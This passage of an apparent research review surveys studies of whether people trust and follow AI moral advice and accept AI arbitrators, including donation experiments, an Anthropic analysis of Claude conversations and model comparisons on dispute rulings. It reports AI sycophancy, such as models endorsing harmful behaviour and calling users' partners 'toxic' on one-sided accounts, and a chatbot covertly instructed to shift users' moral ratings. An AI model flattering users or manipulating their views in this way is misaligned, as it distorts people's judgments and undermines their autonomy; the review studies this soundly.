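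Most people want a human involved even in reading medical scans, a factual task that doesn't depend on anyone's values. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults, asked respondents to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at this task. Even so, 81% wanted to rely on a combination of AI and human, 14% on the human alone and only 3% on the AI alone.

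This is weaker evidence of aversion than it looks. The question did not say that the AI alone would do better than the combination, and a patient could reasonably hope that two readers would catch more than one would. In addition, 84% wanted the AI involved in some way. The poll does show that wanting a human involved is no sign that people regard a task as moral. Someone who wants a human judge in a custody case may object to a machine's values, or may want a second check, as she would for a scan.

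### High ratings and low trust

A person can rate a chatbot's advice highly when she does not know its source, yet say that she does not trust chatbots with morals. Her rating covers only the answer she has read, whereas trust is partly a prediction about answers she has not seen yet, including ones about her own life. Myers and Everett's participants seem to have been reluctant to generalize from one good answer when it came from an AI. She may also want something that the advice itself cannot provide, such as someone to hold responsible if it turns out badly.

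The two kinds of study also gave people different things to judge. Blind raters read the machine's moral reasoning without knowing its source, while participants in the studies by Bigman and Gray and by Eriksson and colleagues mostly had only the machine's name or a short description. When Meincke and colleagues showed readers both the advice and its source, GPT-4 did somewhat worse against Appiah than it had in the blind condition. Knowing the source therefore seems to make readers favor the machine's advice less, but not enough to dismiss advice they can see is good. In another experiment from 2026, people rated the AI's advice higher than the human's even though they knew its source.

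### Whether familiarity helps

If unfamiliarity caused the distrust, it should fade as people use chatbots more. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it (r = 0.22). Experience of a specific use was also associated with greater acceptance of that use. People who already like AI may try more uses of it, but this does not easily explain why the pattern also appeared for uses by organisations, which people often encounter without choosing to. Someone who dislikes AI can still avoid some of these encounters, and the study did not follow anyone over time.

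In 2018, Bigman and Gray found a strong aversion to machines making moral decisions, while in 2025 Myers and Everett found a much weaker effect of the AI label. Bigman and Gray asked about machines that decide who lives, and Myers and Everett asked about advisers whom anyone can ignore. That difference in role could account for the whole change, so these results alone don't show that people have become more accepting.

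Quinnipiac University repeated some of its questions and found little sign of growing trust in AI. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, but the share who trust its information most or almost all of the time barely changed, and was 21% in 2026. The share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. These questions were not about moral advice, and trust in that could have changed differently. But the youngest adults, who report the most familiarity with AI, were also the most opposed to letting the military use it to select targets, by 69% to 24%.

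## Whether people act on AI moral advice

People who say they do not trust machines with morals may still change their minds after hearing a machine's advice, so researchers have to record what people think or do afterwards. Their results so far conflict. Chatbots have shifted people's judgments of imaginary dilemmas, and most people who discussed a personal problem with one later said they had followed its advice. But when people talked to an AI before dividing real money between themselves and a charity, their donations did not differ significantly from those of people who had talked to nobody.

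### Judgments of imaginary dilemmas

There was some reason to expect that AI advice would not change even people's opinions. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) cites earlier research on moral persuasion suggesting that reasons without emotional appeal often leave moral positions unchanged, because people judge moral questions largely by intuition. People's aversion to machines in moral matters would be a further obstacle.

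Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) nonetheless found that ChatGPT's advice clearly influenced participants in an early experiment on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. According to a summary in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), most participants thought the sacrifice was right after reading advice in favour of it, but only a minority did after reading advice against it. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and answering a trolley dilemma has no consequences for the person answering.

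Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared the influence of an AI with that of a group of people. They adapted a classic psychology experiment in which a participant hears everyone else give the same wrong answer before answering. Their 165 participants, recruited for a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, answered 18 trolley-type dilemmas. One group joined a video call with six actors who posed as fellow participants. A second group heard an "AI" announce its verdict on each dilemma, a third heard its verdicts with a sentence or two of moral reasoning, and a control group answered alone. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave answers that most people would find wrong.

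Participants in the first three groups answered aloud and then wrote their answer on a private form.

| What participants heard | Average deviation score (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from the written ones |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 1.12 | 56% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI verdict alone | 1.56 | 0.8% |

The AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the AI that gave only a verdict, by 0.8 standard deviations. Its influence did not differ significantly from that of the human majority, although with only about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. As the last column shows, people who went along with the majority often wrote a different answer in private, while those who agreed with the AI almost always wrote what they had said. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's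 minds, whereas the majority mostly changed what people were willing to say in front of others.

That conclusion needs a stronger study. No group heard humans give reasons, so the experiment can't show whether people would have responded the same way to reasons from a human. The paper is also unclear about its main measure, the deviation score. It says that the reference answers for the score came from the control group, but the researchers had written the script to contradict that group's answers. If the reference answers did come from the control group, a low score could mean that people had resisted the script. The figures support the researchers' reading only if the reference answers were the scripted ones.

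Other evidence suggests that people pay attention to reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice, and reports that few people adopted the advice when the justification was bad. Someone who defers in the strict sense should be equally ready to take advice whether it is justified well or badly, so this result counts against the idea that people just take a chatbot's word on moral questions.

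People may misjudge how much an AI has influenced them. Venerina and colleagues report that participants in Krügel's study underestimated ChatGPT's effect on their judgments and considered themselves unbiased. One participant in Venerina and colleagues' own interviews agreed that the AI knew more about morality than he did, but felt that he had made the decision entirely on his own.

An AI can also persuade people with reasons that someone has selected for their effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), users rated how immoral an event was from 1 to 9 and then discussed it with a chatbot for about five minutes. The chatbot had hidden instructions to raise low ratings and lower high ones without saying so. If the changes lasted, as the title claims, people kept moral opinions they had picked up from a chatbot whose arguments depended on their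 initial ratings. The reasons persuaded these users, so they were not deferring to the chatbot, but they heard only the considerations on one side.

### A conversation about £97

Those participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) put money at stake in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some got no advice. The researchers told everyone truthfully whether they would be talking to an AI or a person, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. The final sample of 572 includes the people who served as human advisers, so only about 420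 decided on a donation.

Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, with an average of 5.64 out of 7 compared with 4.35. The difference is 0.92 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 74% of the time. Participants also rated the AI higher, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more, on rationality, how convincing its advice was and the quality of that advice.

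Participants thought the AI's advice was wise, but their planned donations did not reflect this. They planned to give an average of £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a human and £30.4 after talking to nobody, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The human advisers were other online participants with no special knowledge of charity. They wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525, and the AI was much more likely to share facts about the charity and give reasons for its recommendation. The high ratings therefore show that people preferred an informed, talkative AI to a stranger paid to chat. They might have rated a knowledgeable friend very differently. Of those who talked to a human, 36% did not believe their adviser was human, but the main results were the same among those who did.

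### Why the donations did not move

The AI group donated £4.6 less on average than the group without advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about £10 less to about £1 more, so AI advice could have cut donations by a third or left them unchanged. Maier and colleagues also calculated how much better the data fit "no difference" than a difference. The ratio was only 2.4 to 1 for AI advice against no advice, which is weak evidence, and 5.2 to 1 for AI against human advice. The evidence that AI advice had no influence is therefore weaker than the evidence that it had no more influence than human advice.

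The design may also have made people less likely to change their minds. Those in the advice group had to state how much they meant to give before they received the advice, and this amount strongly predicted their final decision. They may have felt committed to it. The group without advice never stated an initial preference, so the researchers couldn't use initial preferences to make the comparison between the two groups more precise. Even if the average didn't change, the conversation could have led some people to give more and others to give less.

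When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the £97, it gave all of it to the charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversation with participants, it named an amount in 64% of chats, and those amounts averaged only £36.7. Human advisers who named an amount suggested £35.9 on average. Maier and colleagues think that the model adapted to what each participant wanted, and so gave the same advice as people drawn from the same population.

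GPT-5.5 hardly pushed participants toward a demanding moral view, so the null result does not mean that they heard such a view and rejected it. Nobody knows what they would have done if GPT-5.5 had told them to give everything away and kept arguing for it.

### People who say they followed the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a study of 2,302 people in the UK by a team mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

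People followed the AI's advice even when a lot depended on it. Those with very severe problems were the least likely to follow it, but 62% still did. People followed advice that other AI models graded as costly and hard to reverse about as often as advice graded as trivial. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences.

Maier and colleagues measure whether advice changes what people do, while Luettgau's team asks people whether they followed it. Suppose a participant in the donation experiment plans to give £25, the AI calls that a thoughtful amount, and she gives £25. Maier and colleagues would record no change, but if Luettgau's team asked her three weeks later whether she had followed the advice, she would truthfully say yes. The 75.6% rate therefore does not show how many people did something they would not have done otherwise.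 The control group is little help because it also received advice, though on less personal matters.

The results could also differ for other reasons. Luettgau and colleagues relied on people's own reports, which may be inaccurate or may reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted to hear. Their participants were also mostly looking for ways to get something they already wanted, such as better sleep or a new job. Such advice mainly requires factual judgment about what works. Deciding whether to donate required people to weigh their own interests against a stranger's, which is a moral question, and generosity would have cost them money. Relationship advice is probably the closest the UK study comes to moral advice, and 70.5% of those who discussed relationships said they had followed it. But that figure would include advice on meeting new people as well as advice on whether to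 confess an affair.

People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. This suggests that the advice did influence them, because advice that only repeated their own plans would be unlikely to surprise them. But Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how surprising the advice was, so they can't say that surprise caused people to follow it.

### Advice to be selfish or dishonest

When money is at stake, AI advice affects behaviour most clearly when it encourages wrongdoing. In *Corrupted by algorithms?* (2024), Leib, Köbis and colleagues gave participants a chance to earn more by lying. Those who read advice promoting dishonesty lied more, whether a human or an AI had written it. By contrast, in Babin and Chauhan's (2026) work on economic games, as summarised by Maier and colleagues, people preferred human advice to AI advice and behaved more generously after receiving human advice.

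These experiments mostly used written advice that took a fixed position, whereas GPT-5.5 could adjust to each person. That may be why some of them found effects on behaviour that the donation experiment did not. The direction of the advice may also matter. Someone who wants extra money but would feel bad about lying for it has a motive to accept any excuse for the lie, while advice to give money away has to overcome the motive to keep it.

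If people use advice as an excuse, it matters whether others accept it. Leib and colleagues tested this in 2025 with real decisions. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a scheme that offsets carbon emissions. Some had read advice from GPT-4 or from another person. A representative sample of 633 Americans then learned what each decision-maker had chosen and what kind of advice the decision-maker had received. Participants in this sample could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent.

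| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Selfish, from a human | 4.35 |
| Selfish, from an AI | 4.33 |
| Generous, from a human | 6.21 |
| Generous, from an AI | 6.03 |

Participants were slightly more lenient towards people who had received selfish advice. This leniency was worth about 13p to the decision-maker, whether the advice came from an AI or a human. Participants did hold selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI rather than a human, which fits Myers and Everett's finding about blame, but they did not pay to punish them more. People may say that following an AI's advice is a poor excuse, but still treat it as being as good an excuse as following a human's when punishment costs them money.

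People may find it even easier to excuse a dishonest act when they delegate it to an AI than when they ask the AI for advice. Leib and colleagues describe experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2024) in which people could report something honestly or lie for profit. They were more dishonest when they delegated the task to an AI than when they did it themselves. They were also more dishonest when they could give the AI a general goal than when they had to write explicit rules, perhaps because a vague goal let them avoid spelling out the lie. The motive to lie came from the participants rather than the AI, but they might have resisted it if they had been unable to delegate.

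### An adviser that agrees

Sycophancy makes this evidence harder to interpret, because a chatbot that agrees with its users will appear to have influenced them even if it has only repeated their views. The best-known recent study of sycophancy is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. According to the team's university, AI models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than humans did on general requests for advice and dilemmas from Reddit (Stanford University, 2026). They endorsed harmful behaviour in 47% of the cases that involved it. The team then had more than 2,400 people chat with sycophantic or non-sycophantic models, and found that the sycophantic ones decreased people's prosocial intentions and promoted dependence.

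Maier and colleagues object that most of the human answers in the first part came from Reddit, where users expect an argument, so the comparison may make AI look unusually agreeable. Their own experiment avoids this problem because the human advisers were ordinary participants with similar instructions. The AI still affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. This figure includes implicit affirmation, such as building further advice on the plan. But the humans challenged the plan in only 3% of conversations, and the AI never did. When the humans did not affirm a plan, they were mostly neutral about it.

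People seem to notice this agreement but not mind it. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but the more an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was, whether it was an AI or a human.

People who follow an adviser that agrees with them are usually not deferring, by the definition used so far. A councillor who already wants to keep the wood has not adopted a chatbot's judgment when it agrees with her. If she had told the chatbot that she preferred the homes, and it had then praised the homes, she would still have been following her own opinion. To find out whether she defers, a researcher needs an adviser that disagrees with her and does not give in.

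The closest evidence on chatbots with firm views comes from studies that used fixed advice. Krügel's participants read a recommendation that did not depend on their opinions, and Venerina's heard answers that the researchers had written to contradict theirs. Participants' judgments shifted in both studies. The donation experiment, where the AI was free to agree with participants, found no change in behaviour. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it gives a reason to doubt that a chatbot with firm views would have as little influence as a sycophantic one.

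Advice that agrees with people can still change what they do. If a chatbot tells someone who is already fairly sure she was right in a quarrel that she was, she may lose the doubt that might have led her to apologise, even though her opinion hasn't changed. Cheng and colleagues' result is consistent with this, although they measured intentions rather than behaviour. Maier and colleagues looked for a similar effect and found that advice made no significant difference to how confident people felt about their donation.

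Sycophancy does not seem to be the main reason people follow personal advice, either. Luettgau and colleagues found no link between GPT-4o's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. When they analyzed kinds of sycophancy separately, they found that people were more likely to follow advice when GPT-4o flattered them or sought their approval. But they ran that analysis after seeing the main results, so the finding is better treated as something for another study to test.

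### Handing over value judgments in ordinary use

Experiments give people a question and an adviser, so they cannot show how often people hand moral judgments to a chatbot on their own initiative. Sharma and colleagues looked for people doing this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one graded the rest. The researchers worked from summaries of groups of conversations to protect users' privacy. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

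Sharma and colleagues grade how far users hand over value judgments to an AI as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on a question of values but keeps the final say, while in a severe case she systematically leaves moral judgment to it. They say the scale measures "potential" distortion, because a user who hands over a judgment may still get one that fits her own values.

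Severe cases were rare, occurring in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. If people have 100 million chatbot conversations a day, a figure the researchers use for illustration, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds (distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions) together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development.

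In the moderate and severe cases that involved value judgments, users nearly always asked Claude to judge whether they were wrong or whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable. Claude often called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story, and users rarely pushed back. These judgments often matched what the user seemed to want to hear. A woman who describes her partner's faults at length and then asks whether he is manipulative gives the chatbot little reason to disagree.

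The study found no user in the December sample who had clearly ended up with a value judgment that was not their own. It did find signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that users regretted or that did not fit their values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a message Claude had drafted and then said it "wasn't me". But the method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. It would miss users who never noticed that their values had shifted, and probably those who noticed a month later, so finding no cases is very weak evidence that none occurred.

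The grading is also approximate. The model's grade was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, so a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". The researchers say that their figures show broad patterns and are not precise estimates. They published their instructions to the grading model so that others can run the same analysis on other chatbots.

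Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that was not their own, which implies that this second set did contain some detectable cases of distorted values. People may approve of a firm verdict when they get it and regret it only after acting on it. Companies use ratings like these to train chatbots, so they could end up rewarding firm verdicts. But when Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers in training, it neither clearly favoured nor clearly discouraged such responses.

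The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. These figures cover distortion of beliefs and actions as well as value judgments. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released two new models, but continued gradually over several months, so the releases are unlikely to explain all of it. A shift towards personal topics also explains only part of it, because the rate rose within the riskiest topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have complained about simple failures, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. The study looked at conversations one at a time and did not follow individual users, so it cannot show whether anyone was leaving more of their judgments to Claude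 than a year earlier.

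## Acceptance of AI as judge or arbitrator of disputes

In arbitration, two sides agree to let a third party decide their dispute. The loser cannot simply ignore the decision, as a Claude user can ignore advice about her partner, because the winner can ask a court to enforce it, and courts rarely reconsider whether the arbitrator was right. A mediator helps the parties look for a settlement, which either side can reject. A judge's ruling is also binding, but the judge's authority comes from the state and does not depend on the defendant's agreement.

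Accepting an AI's ruling can mean agreeing beforehand to let an AI decide, thinking its procedure is fair, or complying after losing. These do not always go together. A customer may agree to arbitration by accepting an online shop's terms without reading them, think the procedure is unfair, and comply only because a court would enforce the ruling. Researchers have mostly asked people which decision-maker they prefer and how fair a procedure seems. They know much less about compliance, which is harder to study because it requires people who have lost a real dispute decided by an AI.

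### Family quarrels and company disputes

People's willingness to let an AI decide a dispute depends partly on what the dispute is about. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* (Fujita and Watamura, 2026) asked 1,384 Japanese adults whether they preferred an AI or a human to decide each of 46 disputes and crimes, described in one sentence each. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely AI") to 4 ("definitely human").

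| Case | Average preference (above 2.5 favours a human) |
|---|---|
| Two drivers run a red light and collide | 2.46 |
| An online scam | 2.48 |
| Misuse of another company's patent or trademark | 2.52 |
| A company leaks a customer's personal data | 2.54 |
| A company discriminates against women in jobs and pay | 2.74 |
| A municipality violates someone's human rights | 2.75 |
| Theft of a neighbour's valuables | 2.94 |
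| Divorcing parents disagree about custody | 3.00 |
| A married couple files for divorce | 3.06 |

Only the collision and the scam fell on the AI's side of the midpoint, and only slightly. A statistical analysis sorted the cases into two groups, which Fujita and Watamura call institutional (mostly about companies and formal rules) and interpersonal (mostly about families and violence). Institutional cases averaged 2.65 and interpersonal ones 2.89. Participants distinguished the two groups fairly consistently, but the averages differ by only about a quarter of a point, and participants leaned towards a human in both.

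The two sets of ratings were also closely correlated (r = 0.81). Someone who wanted a human for a divorce usually wanted one for a patent case too, so general attitudes to AI may matter more than the kind of dispute. A second study, with 596 participants, supports this. Participants' expectations of AI predicted their acceptance better than anything else the researchers measured, and accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

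In that study, Fujita and Watamura also varied how emotional a dispute was and how typical it seemed. They expected people to want a human for emotional disputes and to accept an AI more readily for common ones with many precedents. Both features affected acceptance, but their effects depended on each other and on participants' gender, how trusting they were, and what they thought of AI, so the results don't support a simple rule that people will accept an AI once a case is routine and unemotional.

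The division between interpersonal and institutional cases differs from the division between factual and evaluative judgments. Participants wanted a human to decide whether someone had stolen a neighbour's valuables, although that is mostly a factual question. Their preference for a human was weaker when the question was whether a municipality had violated someone's rights, which takes more evaluative judgment. People may want a human where they imagine a victim or a broken relationship, whatever kind of judgment the case requires.

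The participants were reacting to single sentences and had nothing at stake. The researchers excluded 616 of the 2,000 participants for failing attention checks, and including them made the difference between the two groups of cases somewhat smaller. The paper's text and table give different averages for several disputes, so the figures for individual cases are approximate.

Family disputes often go to mediation, where an AI can help without deciding anything. Oshio (2025) worked with lawyers on a chatbot that supports family mediators by summarising what people say and rephrasing it more neutrally. Experts thought its responses were neutral and suited to the context, but it had trouble detecting changes in emotion and handling silences. Choi, in *Using AI in My Disputes?*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 152, and found that potential clients were more accepting of mediators who use AI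 to prepare for a session than of those who use it during one. A human still runs the mediation in both studies, so neither tests whether couples would accept an AI as their only mediator.

### A hearing before an algorithm

People who prefer human judges may still think an AI's procedure is fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,710 US adults read about John Smith, who loses a legal case. In one version, he seeks a refund for a camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens. In another, he asks for bail while awaiting trial on a drugs charge. In the third, he receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller he was robbing had a fatal heart attack. Some participants read that a highly competent human had made the decision, and others that a highly competent algorithm had. They rated the fairness of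 the procedure from 1 to 7. The averages below come from the paper's regression results.

| Case | What the decision depends on | Human decides | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | Whether the lens and photos show damage | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail | Whether John is likely to flee or offend again | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Sentence | How to weigh the crime, his character and the stress he was under | 4.97 | 4.42 |

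Across all three cases, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower. Chen and colleagues chose the cases partly because they call for different kinds of judgment. The refund depends on an observable fact, bail on a prediction, and sentencing on a moral weighing of several factors. The gap was widest for sentencing, but the differences between cases were not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the kind of judgment makes no difference, because the reported standard error is compatible with a gap for sentencing anywhere from 0.65 points wider than the gap for the refund to a quarter of a point narrower.

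Chen's participants rated the algorithm's sentencing procedure above 4, the midpoint of the scale. But in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, AI sentencing without human review was among the least acceptable uses of AI. Chen's participants were judging a procedure that was already in place and that the researchers had described as competent. People can oppose introducing AI judges and still think that an AI judge has treated a defendant fairly.

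Some versions gave John a hearing, in which he spoke either to a person or to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. Some also made the decision interpretable, meaning that anyone could follow the reasoning in a flowchart and see how much each factor mattered. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case. In it, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.30. The gap between the fairness ratings for the human and the algorithm was 0.58 points.

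An algorithm with both improvements scored about the same as a human judge with neither. But the improvements raised ratings for human judges by about as much, so a human judge who also listened and explained would still be ahead. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, likewise found with 4,250 participants that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer whether a human or a machine makes them. Chen and colleagues use the term "algorithmic offsetting" for giving the AI procedure more safeguards than the human one. They argue that this is realistic because many human decisions come without a hearing or a clear explanation, and an AI may be able to offer both more cheaply. This is a good argument for using an AI in place of a rushed official, but not in place of a judge who takes the time to listen and explain.

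Chen and colleagues also tried to explain why participants preferred the human procedure. Beliefs about the decision-maker's accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, and beliefs about how thoroughly it had considered the facts for 27%. Beliefs about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he could voice his arguments for only 2%. If this is right, proof that algorithms judge more accurately could shrink the gap. However, the analysis makes the strong assumption that, apart from trust in legal authorities, which the researchers adjusted for, nothing else influences both these beliefs and the fairness ratings. Accuracy is also harder to prove for sentencing than for bail, because a court can check whether people released on bail came back for trial but has no record of correct sentences to compare with an AI's.

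People may see an AI's legal decision as fairer if a human helps make it. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 264 people rate a legal decision after telling them that it came from a human, an AI or both. Participants rated the AI's decision as significantly less fair than the human one, both in its procedure and in how it treated the people involved. They rated the joint decision about as fair as the human one. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 88 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the joint and human decisions.

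Chen and colleagues worry that people who see AI judges as less fair may be less inclined to obey the law, because earlier research links perceived fairness to compliance, but they did not test this. Their participants read about a stranger's loss and might have reacted differently to losing their own money.

### Letting an algorithm divide the money

People with money at stake seem more willing to let an algorithm decide. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, recruited 212 people, nearly all students, through the University of Hamburg. Twenty of them served as human decision-makers. The other 192 earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros) and talent (solving a puzzle). Each then saw a partner's earnings and chose whether an uninvolved person or an algorithm should redistribute their combined tokens. If the partners disagreed, chance determined whose choice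 counted. They did this six times with different partners, and one of the six decisions determined their pay, which averaged €8.72.

Participants chose the algorithm to divide the tokens in 733 of 1,152 choices (64%). There was no set rule for dividing them, and people reasonably disagree about whether someone who won a coin toss should share the winnings, so the task required an evaluative judgment. The outcome was binding on both partners. This result is hard to reconcile with Bigman and Gray's conclusion that people are averse to machines making moral decisions, although the stakes were a few euros, far lower than in a decision about a prisoner's parole.

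An obvious explanation is that people expect a machine to be impartial. To test this, Chugunova and Luhan first had participants choose between two paintings. In one condition, the human decision-maker would learn which painting each partner had chosen and could favour the one who shared their taste, as earlier experiments suggest people sometimes do. The possibility of favouritism made no difference to participants, who chose the algorithm 63.9% of the time when it was present and 63.3% when it was not. But a shared taste in paintings is a very mild reason for bias, and the residents' group might feel differently about an arbitrator who used to work for the builder.

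Participants may instead have preferred the judgment of many people to that of one. The researchers truthfully told them that the algorithm used a survey of several hundred people about what division would be fair. For example, when one partner had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76% of respondents left the tokens alone and 22% split them equally, so the algorithm had a 76% chance of leaving them alone and a 22% chance of splitting them equally. In effect, it drew one respondent's answer at random for each kind of token. Participants who chose the algorithm were letting a machine decide, but its only standard of fairness was the respondents' answers.

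Although most participants had chosen the algorithm, after learning the results they were slightly more satisfied with decisions made by a human, even after the researchers allowed for how the tokens had been divided. Participants tolerated divisions that followed a principle of fairness other than their own, but reacted very badly to divisions that followed no principle, which the algorithm could produce because it relied on chance. The study did not test whether participants would have complied with a decision they disliked, since the researchers paid them whatever the decision-maker had awarded.

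### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Businesses can now submit a real dispute to an AI. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a large US arbitration organisation, announced an "AI arbitrator" for construction cases (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards (arbitrators' decisions). According to Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitral institution had previously used an AI tool to generate awards.

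1. Both parties agree to use the AI arbitrator. The dispute must have only two parties, and they must be willing to have it decided on documents alone, without witnesses. If either party refuses, the case follows the ordinary procedure.
2. The claimant files the claim on an online platform and the other side responds. The AI organises the claims and evidence and proposes a checklist for conflicts of interest, which the parties review.
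3. The AI summarises each side's submissions, and the parties can check that it has understood them.
4. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award.
5. A human arbitrator trained by the association reviews the draft, revises or rejects it as necessary, and issues the final award.

Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* describes how the parties check the summaries, which lets them find out whether the machine has understood them before it decides, somewhat like the hearing in Chen's experiments. The association also reports that in early testing cases took 20–25% less time and cost at least 35% less.

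These advantages had not attracted many users by spring 2026. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had issued no awards as of March, although the association expected to extend it to other kinds of cases later in the year. Simson's *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that many lawyers were excited about the tool but reluctant to be the first to use it.

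The lack of awards in the first few months is weak evidence that businesses reject AI rulings. Few disputes are eligible, and both sides have to agree when each may distrust anything the other proposes. The choice also depends heavily on lawyers, who might have to explain to a client why they lost a case that an AI decided. Still, the companies behaved very differently from the students in Hamburg, who chose an algorithm most of the time when a few euros were at stake. Companies with construction claims apparently preferred to wait until others had tried AI arbitration.

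Parties who agree to this procedure are not fully accepting an AI's ruling, because a human issues the award. How close they come depends on how carefully the human reviews the AI's draft. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusions even when they may be wrong, and thinks arbitrators could end up checking drafts rather than reasoning for themselves. An opinion article on the association's website, AAA's *The AI Arbitrator*, acknowledges the fear of rubber-stamping but argues that reviewers will be especially careful because they know they are part of an experiment. That may be true of the first cases, but it gives little reason to expect the same care once the procedure is routine. If parties find a joint decision as fair as a human one, as Demir's participants did, they might accept rulings that are almost entirely the AI's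 work because a human signed them.

### Which AI decides

Two parties who agree to let "an AI" decide their dispute have not yet chosen which AI will judge it. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer disputes over charges or withdrawals to Kleros, a company that uses randomly selected panels of online jurors to resolve them. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three people who work for or oversee Kleros describe giving 99 of these cases to AI models, with the same instructions and decision rules that the human jurors had received.

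| Model | Rulings for the customer | Rulings for Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The human jurors' results were closer to those of Opus 4.7 than to ChatGPT's. Replacing Opus 4.7 with its successor changed the ruling in 11 cases, ten of them from a win for the customer to a loss. The Kleros team does not report how often a model's rulings change when it judges the same cases twice, so some of these changes could be random. But random changes should go in both directions about equally often, and a split at least as lopsided as ten to one would then occur only about 1% of the time.

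In one case, a customer denied making a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong sign of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak, but ruled for Lemon because the customer had not proved the claim.

The Kleros team expects companies to write the model that favours them into their contracts, and notes that even a clause naming a specific model may not help if an update changes the model's behaviour. The team recommends disclosing which model decided, letting parties object to it, and using panels of several models. Kleros has an interest in the last proposal because its business is resolving disputes with panels. A panel would also help only if its models have different biases. If most models side with the company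 whenever evidence is missing, adding more will make that result more certain.

### Applying rules and deciding what is fair

An AI arbitrator mostly applies rules that the parties or the law have already set. If a subcontractor claims payment for a roof and the builder replies that it leaks, the contract sets what the builder owes for a sound roof, and the documents may show whether the roof was sound. Deciding such a dispute is close to checking compliance, and Nyilasy's participants were more willing to let an AI check compliance than choose the rules.

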